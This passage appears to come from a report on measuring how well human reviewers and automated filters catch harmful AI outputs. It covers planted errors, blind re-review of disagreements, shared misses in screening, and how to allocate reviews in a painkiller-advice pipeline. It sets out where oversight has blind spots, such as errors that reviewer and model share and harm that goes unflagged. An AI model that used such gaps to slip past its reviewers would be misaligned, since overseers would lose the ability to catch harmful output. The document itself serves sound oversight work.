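A small number of planted errors gives only a rough measure of reviewers' catch rate. If they catch 16 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

A more serious problem is that planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of garbled digits but only 31% of the errors that required knowing the accounting rules, so an operator who planted only garbled digits would have reported only the higher rate. The model's own past mistakes make more realistic tests, but an operator can use only those that somebody has already noticed. For example, nobody would think to plant friendly dosage advice before knowing that the model gets it wrong.

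Planting errors can also make reviewers more suspicious. If a model errs on 5% of items and the operator plants errors in another 5%, reviewers see twice as many mistakes. The added suspicion is welcome while the planting continues, but the measured catch rate would no longer hold if the planting stopped. The operator also has to remove every planted label from the record before training a model on it, and intercept any planted draft before it reaches a patient.

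### Blind re-review of disagreements

When a person and a model disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so reviewing disagreements is an efficient way to find mistakes. Whoever settles a disagreement should not know which judgment came from the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check an automated evaluator of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to help with something dangerous. The evaluator judged whether each attempt had worked.

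Experts labelled 600 responses, and the evaluator disagreed with them on 84. Reviewers then judged those 84 again, seeing only the request and the response, and reversed the human label in 18 cases. Experts had called 74 of the 84 successful jailbreaks, and reviewers changed 16 of those to unsuccessful. They changed 2 of the other 10 to successful. With the revised labels, the evaluator's estimated miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%. Reviewers reclassified all five GPT-5.5 responses that experts had first labelled as jailbroken.

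According to the second reading, more than a fifth of the disputed human labels were therefore wrong, and they would otherwise have counted as the evaluator's errors. But re-reading only the disagreements favours the evaluator. With yes-or-no labels, every reversal turns a disagreement into an agreement, so its score can only rise, in this case from 86% to 89%. Some of the 516 labels that agreed with the evaluator would probably have changed too, but nobody re-examined them in that pass. Where two experts had labelled the same response, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.80, which implies that they differed on about one response in ten. Re-reading a random sample of agreements along with the disagreements would correct for this.

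Re-reviewing only the cases where the person and the machine disagree misses any error they share, because they agree on those cases. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) notes that, in eye scans, a third reader can correct the AI only where the human readers did not make the same mistake.

The German screening figures give an idea of how many shared misses this can hide. Radiologists and the AI both found 92 of the 115 cancers, the radiologists alone found 13, and the AI alone found 10. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to have missed only one or two cancers (13 × 10 / 92 ≈ 1.4). Yet at the rates in the Swedish trial, about 24 to 27 women in a group the size of the German one would be diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. Some of those cancers would have grown after the scan and others would not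 have been visible on it, but the true number of shared misses is still probably well above two.

A second filter can reveal some of the relevant studies that the first one missed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) used written rules to pick relevant studies from 1,743 records, then applied a second set of rules that relied on subject headings instead of the text of the abstract. The two sets differed on 250 records, and checking those turned up three eligible studies that the first set had missed. Reference lists had already supplied three more, so the first set had missed 6 of the 26 studies in the final review. The comparison could not reveal relevant studies among the roughly 1,350 records that both sets rejected.

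In the painkiller pipeline, blind re-review changes which design is better. Reviewers who see suggestions miss 7 harmful outputs that the model labelled correctly. If the second reading is always right, re-review recovers these and raises the number caught from 141 to 148. Reviewers who work without suggestions miss 27 such outputs, and re-review raises their number from 128 to 155. Unassisted reviewers make more mistakes, but most of those mistakes conflict with the model's label, so re-review can catch them. This design also produces many more disagreements to re-read.

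### Dividing 500 reviews

Suppose the operator of the painkiller pipeline can afford 500 reviews a day and now spends all of them on flagged outputs, with suggestions. To free up 100, it raises the filter's threshold so that only 400 outputs are flagged. Assume that the 100 dropped outputs include 10 harmful ones. The queue then holds 150 harmful outputs, and the unflagged pile holds 50 among 9,600. Software assigns the queue at random to two groups:

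| Type of review | Reviews per day | Harmful outputs caught per day | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, suggestion visible | 300 | about 99 | Harm to remove, and how often reviewers overrule the model |
| Flagged, judged before the suggestion appears | 100 | about 30 | The model's score against independent labels, and how far suggestions move people |
| Random unflagged | 100 | about one every two days | How much harm the filter misses, and what kind |

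At 100 blind judgments a day, the operator has 200 after two days, enough to detect a 10-point shift in agreement with the model. These judgments don't cover outputs that the filter left out, and they don't reveal errors that the model and an unassisted reviewer both make.

Random reviews of unflagged outputs take many days to give a useful estimate. If reviewers find nothing harmful in one day's sample of 100, up to 3% of the unflagged outputs, or 288, could still be harmful. After 30 days, reviewers will have read 3,000 outputs and found about 16 harmful ones, if they recognise every harmful output they read. They can then estimate that the filter misses between about 29 and 83 harmful outputs a day and that its recall is between 64% and 84%.

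Under this plan, reviewers catch about 129 harmful outputs a day instead of 141, mostly because 10 harmful outputs no longer reach the queue. But the random reviews also turn up examples of harm that the filter misses, such as friendly dosage advice, which the operator can use to retrain it. If the retrained filter caught half of the 50 outputs that the old one missed, reviewers would find about 20 more a day, which is more than the 12 they lost.
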